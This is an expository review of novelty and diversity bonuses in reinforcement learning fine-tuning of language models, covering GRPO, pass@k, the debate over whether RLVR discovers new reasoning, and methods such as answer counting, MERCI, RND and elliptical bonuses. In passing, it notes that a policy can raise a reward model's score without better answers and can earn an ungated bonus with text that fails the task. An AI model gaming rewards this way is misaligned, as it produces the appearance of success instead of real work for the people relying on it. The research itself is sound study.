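# Novelty and diversity bonuses in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

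## Why researchers reward novelty when fine-tuning language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and generates a response by sampling one token at a time. Pretraining on a large body of text sets these probabilities, and developers often adjust them afterward with reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt several times, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each response sampled during training a rollout.

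Researchers add novelty and diversity bonuses to the reward because reinforcement learning tends to narrow a language model's output to a few familiar answers, which makes less familiar solutions harder to find. A novelty bonus rewards a response that differs from what the model has produced before or is likely to produce, while a diversity bonus rewards one that differs from the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

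### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The policy then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the policy can raise its score without giving better answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift.

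A program can directly check the outcome of many reasoning tasks, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with such a program, called a verifier. In the standard mathematical setting, the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and for code, the verifier runs unit tests. Two correct solutions earn the same reward whether or not they use the same method.

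### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most RLVR training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, or one of its variants. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in that work). The reward model or verifier scores them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then measures each reward against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

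The result $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't need that network.

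Suppose four rollouts answer one algebra problem. Two solve it correctly by factoring, one solves it correctly by graphing, and one makes an arithmetic error. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the (population) standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, about 0.58, and the wrong one has −0.75/0.433, about −1.73. The graphing rollout has the same advantage as each factoring rollout, but because factoring appeared twice, it receives twice as much reinforcement in total.

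If all four rollouts had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls this a basic limitation of RLVR, because a group without a correct answer gives no effective learning signal and training stalls on that problem. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, skips groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, as its objective in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) shows.

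DAPO also changes GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability by ignoring any gain beyond a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at probability 0.70 can rise to 0.84, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so rare tokens can gain the least probability. DAPO sets the upper and lower limits separately and loosens the upper one, typically by raising its $\varepsilon$ to 0.28. Researchers often use this change as the baseline when they evaluate a bonus.

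### Why the policy narrows

An update can reinforce only what the policy has sampled. If a policy solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time and by an unusual one 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 94% chance of including the familiar method at least once and a 15% chance of including the unusual one. The familiar method gains probability in nearly every round, and since probabilities sum to one, part of that gain can come at the expense of the unusual method. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, in which correct responses that are already likely get sampled more, reinforced more, and take a growing share of all correct responses.

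Researchers track the loss of variety through entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{t} \pi(t)\log \pi(t)$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the probability of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. It falls sharply early in RLVR training, a pattern known as entropy collapse. Final answers also become less varied. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model, a version fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model, and a version fine-tuned the same way and then trained further with reinforcement learning. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, both kinds of training reduced the variety of answers, and reinforcement learning reduced it much more.

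Whether this matters depends on how one counts success. Accuracy on a single attempt usually rises. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, may not. To estimate it, an evaluator samples $n$ answers to a problem, with $n \ge k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With ten samples, two of them correct, and $k=3$, there are 120 possible sets, of which 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. This counting formula avoids the bias of plugging the observed accuracy of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.49. Benchmarks report the average pass@$k$ over problems.

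Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a base model solves two test problems with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02. Its pass@1 is 0.16, but with 256 attempts per problem it almost always solves both. If training raises the first probability to 0.90 and drops the second to zero, pass@1 nearly triples to 0.45 while pass@256 falls to 0.5. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting such lost problems separately because a better average hides them, although its evidence covers only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. The problems a model solves only occasionally are also the ones where repeated attempts and a search over candidates help.

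### Discovery or sharpening

The same measurements are used in a dispute over whether RLVR can lead language models to strategies no one has shown them, as reinforcement learning did in games such as Go. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early reason to doubt that it can. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not improve pass@k. The paper's explanation was that training had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without improving its underlying capabilities.

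*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. It measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

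A base model with hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the models still solved. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such questions, and 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The results followed the same pattern on code, where passing all unit tests by luck is close to impossible. The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, and each trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

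Researchers also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still fell short of the base model, so lost randomness explains only part of the narrowing.

With 640 attempts per problem, Deng and colleagues found that training made some problems solvable and others unsolvable, though reinforcement learning left more problems unsolved than fine-tuning on worked solutions did. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, a project that trained for much longer than usual and reported lasting gains on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaus on others. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the policy gets better at simple steps it can already solve, and can then chain them into new solutions that the base model did not produce.

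Chen and colleagues reply most directly to Yue and colleagues, accepting the decline at large $k$ but disputing what it means. With eight rollouts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of one in eight. At that rate, pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further updates on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but they keep concentrating the policy, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of training problems with seven or eight successes out of eight grew from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They argue that a decline in overall pass@256 can therefore hide real gains.

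They offer two pieces of evidence for such gains. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When they restricted updates to problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The "unsolvable" problems therefore include some with rare solutions that training may only have made common. The second finding is more relevant to reward design. With no correct rollout to reinforce, the updates can only have worked by making wrong answers less likely, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that signal when every answer in the group is wrong.

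Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two camps in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some common and others rare, and then fine-tuned it with GRPO. Coverage (the share of inputs classified correctly within $k$ attempts) shrank when fine-tuning started from the pretrained network, but not when it started from random parameters. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. If language models behave the same way, RLVR should expand what a model can do in unfamiliar domains, where there is little to forget, and seem to shrink it in mathematics, where forgotten easy problems outweigh newly solved hard ones. This fits the published results fairly well, though a digit classifier is very different from a reasoning model.

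Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training but present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the model's final output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as open.

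Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense nothing it writes is new to it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a workable test, which is that the boundary has moved if problems that were unsolved under a large sampling budget become solvable under the same budget. Like Chen and colleagues, it identifies problems that yield no correct rollout as the obstacle. Both camps can agree on this obstacle, and it is enough to motivate a bonus. A bonus might enable RLVR to discover new solutions if it currently only sharpens existing abilities, or help it discover more and forget less if it already discovers a little.

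### Three older ideas

Reinforcement learning faced this difficulty long before language models, in games where an agent could wander for hours without scoring. The simplest remedy is to count how many times the agent has visited each state $x$ (a position in a maze, say) and give it a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(x)}$, where $N(x)$ is the count: 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth. But video-game screens rarely repeat exactly, and long texts hardly ever do. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) therefore used a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often something similar has occurred. A density model gives the screen a probability $\rho$, trains on it once, and gives it a new probability $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is $\rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$, which is small when training on the screen changes the model's estimate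 a lot. The bonus helped enormously in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards, but they warned that it can do harm in easier games by distorting the reward.

Curiosity methods use prediction instead of counting. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. The bonus disappears as situations become familiar and predictable. The weakness is that noise never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep returning to it indefinitely.

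Random network distillation (RND) also uses prediction error as the bonus, but changes what is predicted. One network, the target, has random parameters that never change. A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce the target's output on everything the agent encounters, so its error is larger on unfamiliar inputs. Because the target is a fixed function of the input, the predictor never has to predict a random outcome. For a language model, the input can be the model's internal activations as it processes a response.

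### What a bonus has to specify

Carrying these ideas over to text takes four decisions. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use a reward that shows all of them compactly. Leaving out a penalty on overlong responses, it is

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda \cdot r_{\text{novelty}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

The designer of a novelty bonus first chooses what to score, such as the final answer, the wording, the token probabilities, or an embedding (a vector that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together). Punjwani and Goldblum score internal activations with random network distillation (RND). This choice determines what counts as new. A reworded proof, for example, can earn a bonus for new wording but not for a new final answer.

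A novelty score also depends on what a response is compared with. If it is compared with earlier responses from training, it stops counting as novel once the policy has produced enough similar ones. Comparing it only with other responses sampled for the same prompt requires no record of past responses, but can reward the same differences each time the prompt is reused.

The next step is to combine the bonus with the task reward. Punjwani and Goldblum add the bonus with a weight $\lambda$; other designs multiply the two, or change the advantage after normalisation. In the algebra example, adding 0.5 to the reward of the graph solution makes the rewards 1, 1, 1.5 and 0. The advantages become roughly 0.23, 0.23, 1.15 and −1.61, so the graph solution now has five times the advantage of a factoring solution. The bonus also lowers the advantages of the two factoring solutions, even though they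 are correct and their quality hasn't changed.

The last decision is whether to gate the bonus, which means giving it only to responses that pass a test of correctness or quality, as the factor $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ does. Without a gate, if the most unusual of four wrong answers gets a bonus of 0.5 and the others get none, its advantage is 1.73, the same as for a lone correct answer in a group of four. A bonus of 0.05 gives the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale. A small weight therefore doesn't limit the bonus's effect when the verifier scores every response in a group equally, and a policy can learn to earn the bonus with text that doesn't solve the problem.

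A bonus of this kind differs from the entropy bonus, an older and more common method that adds the entropy $H$ to the training objective. Suppose the policy gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1. The surprise of the drawn token, $-\log \pi(t)$, is 0.11 for the common token and 2.30 for the rare one (in natural logarithms). The entropy is the probability-weighted average of these two values, 0.33, whichever token the policy draws. An entropy bonus therefore rewards a spread-out distribution, while a bonus on a sampled response can favour an unusual solution that turned out to be correct.

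Entropy alone is an unreliable guide to performance. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* found that rewards unrelated to the correct answer can lower a policy's entropy through the clipping rule, and that forcing entropy down is not enough to improve results. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train on pass@k directly instead of using either kind of bonus. They argue that exploration incentives add an auxiliary goal whose weight needs careful tuning.

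Researchers who do want a bonus disagree about what it should reward. Some would reward rarity, following count-based exploration methods, or the model's uncertainty, following curiosity-based ones. Others would reward differences among the answers to a single prompt, arguing that a policy that maintains several approaches will not collapse onto one. These proposals all add the bonus to the final model's reward. Punjwani and Goldblum would instead give it only to a separate model that explores and is never deployed.

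## The case for rewarding what the model has rarely produced

Suppose a policy has answered 12 to the same problem in forty rollouts, and the verifier has rejected it every time. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong, so the next rollout is likely to end in 12 again. Researchers who favour novelty bonuses see this as a waste of samples. A record of past attempts would show that the policy has often tried 12 but never 15, and a bonus based on that record could raise the reward for 15.

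The case for rewarding rare outputs rests on "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a principle from older work on exploration that treats an option as promising until enough trials have shown otherwise. Raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus makes a policy more random without regard to what it has already tried. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this undirected exploration and points out that it can be exponentially inefficient when the reward depends on a long, precise sequence of steps. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) argues that since agents with exploration bonuses learned complex behaviour in games from scratch, a similar bonus might let language models do more than sharpen their existing abilities.

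Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, offer evidence that ordinary training explores poorly. They compared all the samples drawn during a GRPO run with the same number of samples from the base model. The run solved training questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer of them, and it produced fewer distinct answers to the questions it hadn't solved. An unsolved question produces no updates of its own, so its answers would stay as varied as the base model's if training on other questions didn't affect them. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones, so the policy explores less on the questions it has yet to solve.

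### What counts as a repeat

Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so a count-based bonus has to treat some responses as the same even when their wording differs. If the rule for matching them is too loose, every response counts as a repeat and the bonus can't distinguish rare responses from common ones.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to count reasoning traces by their embeddings. The standard method inverts a large matrix that summarises every embedding so far, which they thought required too much computation. They instead used SimHash, which reduces an embedding to a short string of bits by recording which side of several random planes it falls on. The bit strings divide the embedding space into cells, and the number of earlier traces in a cell serves as the pseudo-count. They found that most traces fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so a new line of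 reasoning and a familiar one could have similar counts and receive similar bonuses.

Dai and colleagues concluded that a fixed embedding captures too little of a long chain of reasoning, so they abandoned counting and based their bonus on the model's uncertainty. But their trial of counting was preliminary and used only one hashing scheme. Other researchers still keep a record of what the model has produced but have changed what they record.

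### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues avoid comparing chains of reasoning by counting only where they end. Even with a large number of samples, their base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, few enough to count exactly. A program treats mathematically equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. If the policy has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

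$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

In the example above, another rollout ending in 12 earns a bonus of about 0.16, while the first one ending in 15 earns 1. Training multiplies this bonus by a weight and adds it to the advantage. It also leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the bonus can only change the reasoning. Otherwise the policy could learn to attach an unusual number to the same reasoning.

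They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition questions from the MATH dataset and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 3,840 harder ones, with three random seeds each, and tested both on four other sets of competition problems. Compared with GRPO, the bonus helped both models solve more training questions and try more distinct answers on the ones they hadn't solved. On the test problems, the bonus significantly improved only the Llama model's results.

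Song and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the formula and the task. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule suits noisy rewards, where the error in an estimated average shrinks at that rate with more trials. A verifier scores a given answer the same way every time, so one rejection is enough to show that 12 is wrong. But the policy still receives half the full bonus the fourth time it gives that answer. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers in this way harms performance on new questions.

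Their remedy is to subtract a baseline from the bonus, so that familiar answers lose reward. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group, and another subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the adjusted bonus raises an answer's reward for its first three appearances, has no effect on the fourth, and lowers the reward after that. Both versions drop the bonus when every rollout in the group is correct. Otherwise, the right answer to an easy question would soon appear often enough that training would start to discourage it.

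Both versions improved test results across models and datasets, and the constant baseline had the best pass@$k$ at every $k$ in most settings. It improved slightly less on training questions but still beat GRPO there. In long GRPO runs, even pass@$k$ began to fall, and the constant baseline reduced this problem.

The reason the constant helps is less clear. Song and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged. The improvement may come from less noisy updates, or from dropping the bonus in all-correct groups, where the original version kept it. Either way, rewarding answers the policy has seldom tried doesn't by itself explain the better test scores.

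A record of past answers also doesn't guarantee variety at any one moment. The policy could collect the largest bonus by giving the same rare answer in every rollout, which would leave pass@$k$ no higher than pass@1. Song and colleagues therefore tried a second bonus that ignores history and penalises repetition within the group of $n$ rollouts:

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

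If five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, the penalties are 4/8, 1/8 and 0. (A positive version, which gave each unique answer a bonus of 1, made no meaningful difference.)

The historical bonus explored better during training, solving more training questions and accumulating more distinct answers than the within-group penalty. The two reached similar peaks on the test problems, but the penalty left a more varied model, with higher pass@$k$ at large $k$ by the end of training. On unsolved training questions, a group of eight rollouts contained 5.39 distinct answers with the penalty, 4.86 with the historical bonus and 4.81 with GRPO, so the historical bonus barely increased variety within a group. However, a policy could satisfy the penalty by repeating the same eight wrong answers in every group, without ever trying a new one.

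Song and colleagues also analyze theoretically when counting answers can replace counting chains of reasoning. They consider $K$ possible chains that lead to a much smaller number of answers, $m$. In the worst case, knowing the answers doesn't help, and a learner may still have to try the chains one by one. If learning from one chain carries over to others with the same answer, the total reward lost over $T$ attempts grows no faster than $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, which depends on $m$ but not on $K$. Such carryover seems plausible for a language model because all its responses share the same parameters, but it remains an assumption.

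The method only works for tasks with short, checkable answers, as Song and colleagues say. It also can't reward a new way of reaching the same answer. For example, it counts solutions by factoring and by graphing together if they give the same result.

### Counting with coin flips

MERCI, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses a coin-flipping network to estimate how often the reasoning itself has occurred. The network does this without storing the reasoning or assigning it a probability. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris introduced coin-flipping networks in 2023 for reinforcement learning in general.

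Each time a state $s$ occurs, the method draws a label of $d$ random numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then trains a network $f$ to predict the label from the state, using squared error. Nothing about the state reveals how the coins will land. If the state has occurred $N$ times with labels $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the prediction with the smallest error is their average:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

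Positive and negative flips cancel as visits accumulate, so this average shrinks toward zero. For a single coin, the expected square of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j] = \frac{1}{N}$$

When $i = j$, the product is always 1, and there are $N$ such terms. When $i \neq j$, the flips are independent and their product averages zero. The double sum is therefore $N$, and dividing by $N^2$ leaves $1/N$. Averaging the squares over all $d$ coins makes the estimate steadier:

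$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s)\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

After one visit, every entry of the prediction is +1 or −1, so the result is exactly 1. After four visits, the average of a coin's flips is ±1 with probability 1/8, ±1/2 with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Its expected square is 1/8 + 1/8, or 1/4. After 100 visits, a typical average is about 0.1 away from zero, and the expected square is 0.01. The square roots of these values are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which are the bonuses an exact count would give.

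Zhang and colleagues use 20 coins. The estimate of $1/N$ after 100 visits is then typically off by about 30%, so a true count of 100 may be estimated as anywhere from roughly 75 to 145. That is accurate enough to tell common states from rare ones.

If the network represents two texts in nearly the same way, it gives them nearly the same prediction, so their labels average together and they share a count. The network's representation therefore determines what counts as a repeat, and texts don't need to be sorted into cells. But the derivation covers only texts the network has trained on. For a text unlike any of those, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Zhang and colleagues first train the network on responses from the base model so that poor early estimates don't misdirect the policy.

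In MERCI, a state is the response up to a given token. A second copy of the language model processes it, and a small added network makes the coin-flip prediction. Unlike actions in many environments, appending a token has only one possible result, so only the reward is uncertain. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the variance of a response's value is at most the sum of the variances at each token, and the bonus is the square root of that sum. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, the bonus is 10. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 100 and overstate the uncertainty of long responses. Deriving variance from counts still requires assuming that reward estimates improve with repeated visits, which Song and colleagues question for a verifier.

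MERCI takes several more steps to compute its final bonus. It keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each response, discards isolated spikes, and removes content that has no use in the task, such as Python code. It divides the remaining total by the response's length, then takes the square root. Only responses whose result is above their group's average receive a bonus. The bonus is capped at half the size of the original advantage, so it can soften the penalty for a wrong answer but can't turn it into a reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, the original advantage is zero, so the cap reduces the bonus to zero as well.

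Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding MERCI to GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% and average pass@$k$ from 65.8% to 67.4%, where $k$ ranged from 8 to 256 depending on the benchmark. Adding it to DAPO raised the averages from 42.2% to 44.9% and from 66.9% to 69.0%. Single-attempt accuracy improved on all six benchmarks, but with GRPO, pass@$k$ rose on three and fell slightly on the other three. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a 30-problem exam, where pass@256 was 53.3% (16 problems) for the base model, 50.0% (15) after GRPO and 60.0% (18) with MERCI.

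A second experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. After training on one benchmark, Bird, the model with MERCI scored 78.0% on another, Spider, when it gave its single most likely answer, compared with 74.7% for GRPO alone. The bonus did much less to preserve coverage. The base model's pass@16 on Spider was 94.6%, which fell to 82.9% with GRPO alone and 85.6% with MERCI, so the bonus prevented less than a quarter of the loss.

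In ablations, removing the filter for irrelevant content lowered average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics to 38.9%, below plain GRPO. Adding standard deviations instead of variances, a choice the theory warns against, lowered it only to 41.9%. The coin-flipping network had given high scores to Python code in mathematical answers as well as to unusual reasoning, so someone had to specify which kinds of rare text to reward.

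### Prediction error on whole responses

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation (RND), with the predictor's error as the novelty score. The predictor receives each complete response as one input, which takes less computation than scoring the response after every token. Gao and colleagues also found that scoring after every token worked badly. Five rollouts of 253 to 701 tokens produce 2,434 partial responses for the predictor to learn from, most of them short. Every rollout produces short partial responses, but only long rollouts produce long ones, so the predictor trains on few long texts and they look novel.

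They award the bonus only to wrong answers, reasoning that correct ones need no further exploration, and add it after GRPO has computed the advantages. In a group of five with one correct answer, the correct answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. The bonus is at most 0.5, so it can cancel the penalty on the most novel wrong answer while training continues to discourage the others. If all five are wrong, their advantages start at zero and the bonus makes the more novel ones positive. Training then makes similar responses more likely, so that one might eventually be right.

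The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school problems from GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8% with GRPO to 82.5%. On Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers it rose from 67.1% to 71.3%, and on the harder set with only four-number puzzles it rose from 38.7% to 47.4%. These are averages over five runs, and results on the four-number set varied by about five points between runs. The gains were larger where GRPO's accuracy was lower, as the theory of sparse rewards predicts, since harder problems produce more groups without a correct answer.

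Two comparisons make the gains look smaller. DAPO without any bonus scored 46.9% on the four-number puzzles, almost as high as GRPO with the bonus, and adding the bonus raised DAPO's score only to 49.2%. On AIME 2024, Gao and colleagues report a 22% improvement in pass@1, equivalent to solving 11 of 30 problems instead of 9. Their tests of the separate design choices are inconclusive. On the easier Countdown set, RND alone raised accuracy to 69.4%, restricting it to wrong answers raised it to 70.7%, and adding it after the advantage calculation raised it to 71.3%. The last two increases are each smaller than the two-point spread between runs.

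Gao and colleagues show that the predictor's error falls more slowly during training with the bonus, which they take as evidence that the policy explores more. But the bonus rewards the policy for responses that the predictor gets wrong, so the error could stay high even if the reasoning isn't new. The networks are also tiny, with 16-dimensional embeddings and layers of 16, 8 and 1 units. Gao and colleagues say that the networks don't need a complex understanding of meaning and only have to indicate how often similar responses have occurred. It is hard to know which responses count as similar in a network of that size, and this may depend more on the choice of tokens than on the argument.

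*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), which works on games, identifies two further weaknesses of RND. RND depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and the bonus fades as the predictor learns to generalise, which can happen before the agent has explored everything. Gao and colleagues prevent the fading by rescaling the errors in each batch so that the least familiar response always gets the maximum score. They then reduce the bonus on a fixed schedule, which gives them control over its size. But because of the rescaling, the most unusual response in a batch gets a bonus even if the predictor has seen many like it.

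### Hidden states and the elliptical bonus

Tuyls and colleagues wanted a measure of novelty that uses what the language model already knows and doesn't require another network. They take the model's last hidden layer, the internal vector from which it computes the next token's probabilities, and average it over all tokens in the response. In their tests, this average was more than twice as sample-efficient as the vector from the final token alone. The novelty of a response with vector $h$, given earlier vectors $h_j$, is

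$$b(h) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the earlier vectors have covered each direction, and its inverse gives less weight to well-covered directions. The term $\lambda I$, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the bonus finite in directions that no vector has covered. Researchers call the bonus elliptical because vectors with equal scores lie on an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

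The formula generalizes counting. Suppose $h$ has length 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the record contains $n$ exact copies of $h$. The bonus is then $1/(1+n)$, which is 1 with no copies, 0.5 after one and 0.1 after nine. A vector at right angles to everything in the record still scores 1, and one that partly overlaps with the record scores somewhere in between. Because the bonus depends on how similar responses are, the method doesn't require deciding whether two of them are the same.

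Dai and colleagues had judged that this type of matrix calculation required too much computation. Tuyls and colleagues make it practical by compressing each vector with a random projection, to 512 dimensions in most of the tests that involved no training. They also subtract the average vector for the prompt, which removes what the responses to that prompt have in common. This may be why their vectors separate responses that a hash would put together, though neither group tested this explanation.

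They first tried the bonus without any training. For each question they sampled thousands of responses, usually 6,400, and chose which to verify by repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made verification over 50% more efficient than random selection on GSM8K, MATH, a set of Python problems and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. The gains were largest on hard questions. Weaker models benefited less, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen sometimes did worse than random, which suggests that the bonus depends on how well the model represents the problem. The bonus also failed on responses sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent text looked novel.

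Selection reduces the number of checks but not the computation, since the model has to generate every candidate first. It is most useful when each check takes a lot of time or money. In a test on protein sequences, random selection needed an average of 240 candidates to find a plausible one, while the elliptical bonus needed fewer than seven. The criterion for plausibility was a pair of scores from a program that predicts protein structure, so the result still needs to be confirmed in a laboratory.

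For training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the GRPO reward with a weight of 0.01. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight rollouts per question and averaged results over three runs. Plain GRPO again fell below the base model at large $k$, but with the bonus, pass@$k$ matched or exceeded the base model's. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to match GRPO's pass@256, and across the three benchmarks it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts than GRPO. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long with the bonus.

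Tuyls and colleagues also compared the elliptical bonus with Unlikeliness, an earlier method that favours responses with low probability under the policy. The elliptical bonus matched the pass@256 of Unlikeliness with 2.1 to 4.1 times fewer attempts, although Unlikeliness was slightly ahead on AIME below 64 attempts. To isolate the two bonuses, they left out other parts of Unlikeliness, including a strong KL penalty that its creators had found to protect pass@$k$, so the full method might have come closer.

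These training results are only weak evidence for keeping a record of past outputs. Tuyls and colleagues rebuild $\Sigma$ for every batch from the current group of rollouts, so the policy gets no reward for avoiding what it tried in earlier batches. The elliptical bonus is therefore a diversity bonus during training.

The small weight also determines where the bonus has most effect. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a difference of at most 0.01 hardly matters beside a reward gap of 1. When all eight answers are correct, normalisation scales the same difference up until it matters about as much as that reward gap would. The bonus should therefore mostly affect questions the policy already solves every time, encouraging it to keep solving them in different ways. If narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones, as Song and colleagues found, this could help with unsolved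 questions too.

Tuyls and colleagues also show that responses from the model trained with the bonus are much less probable under the base model than responses from the GRPO model, and take this as a sign that training has gone beyond sharpening. The pass@$k$ results are better evidence, because the probability comparison includes wrong responses, which can also be improbable. Tuyls and colleagues considered using the same novelty score to choose which rollouts to train on, without changing the reward, but judged a bonus in the reward more practical and efficient.

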